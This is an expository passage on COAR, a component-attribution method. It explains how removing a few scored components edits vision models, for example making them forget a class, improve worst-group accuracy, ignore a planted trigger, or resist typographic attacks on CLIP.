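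### Edits that need only partial knowledge

Many practical edits don't require an explanation of the whole model. Someone who wants to remove one fault needs to know which components contribute to it and whether removing them causes damage elsewhere. Shah and colleagues tested how far COAR's weights could serve this purpose. They compared each component's average weight $\mu_i$ on target images $T$, where they wanted a change, with its average on reference images $R$:

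$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the weights, and $|T|$ and $|R|$ are the numbers of images. A strongly negative score means the component hurts performance on the target images much more than on the others, so they removed the components with the lowest scores. To make a model worse at something, they removed the components with the highest scores.

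| Purpose | Components removed | Accuracy on the target images | Effect elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% → 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Improve the worst group in Waterbirds | 210 | 64% → 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| Improve the worst group in CelebA | 26 | 47% → 85% | Test accuracy fell by 5% |
| Ignore a blue square planted in training images | 25 | 37% → 84% | At most 1% |
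| Resist real typographic attacks on CLIP | 300 | 54% → 86% | Accuracy without attacks preserved |

Removing about 1% of the components or less produced these large changes, and the edits needed few examples. The CLIP edit used 15 pairs of pictures with and without printed text, and it also worked on handwritten labels. It gained 32 points, close to the 31 that Hufe and colleagues gained on the same pictures by switching off eight attention heads in a different ViT-B. COAR did this without labelling any components, so a narrow edit can succeed even when no one knows what the removed components represent.

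Labels still help predict an edit's side effects. If a head carries written text, removing it will probably make CLIP worse at reading, and Hufe and colleagues found that it did. Someone looking at a list of 300 rows of weights would not know to test reading. Shah and colleagues checked their CLIP edit on pictures without added text, where a loss of reading ability would hardly show.
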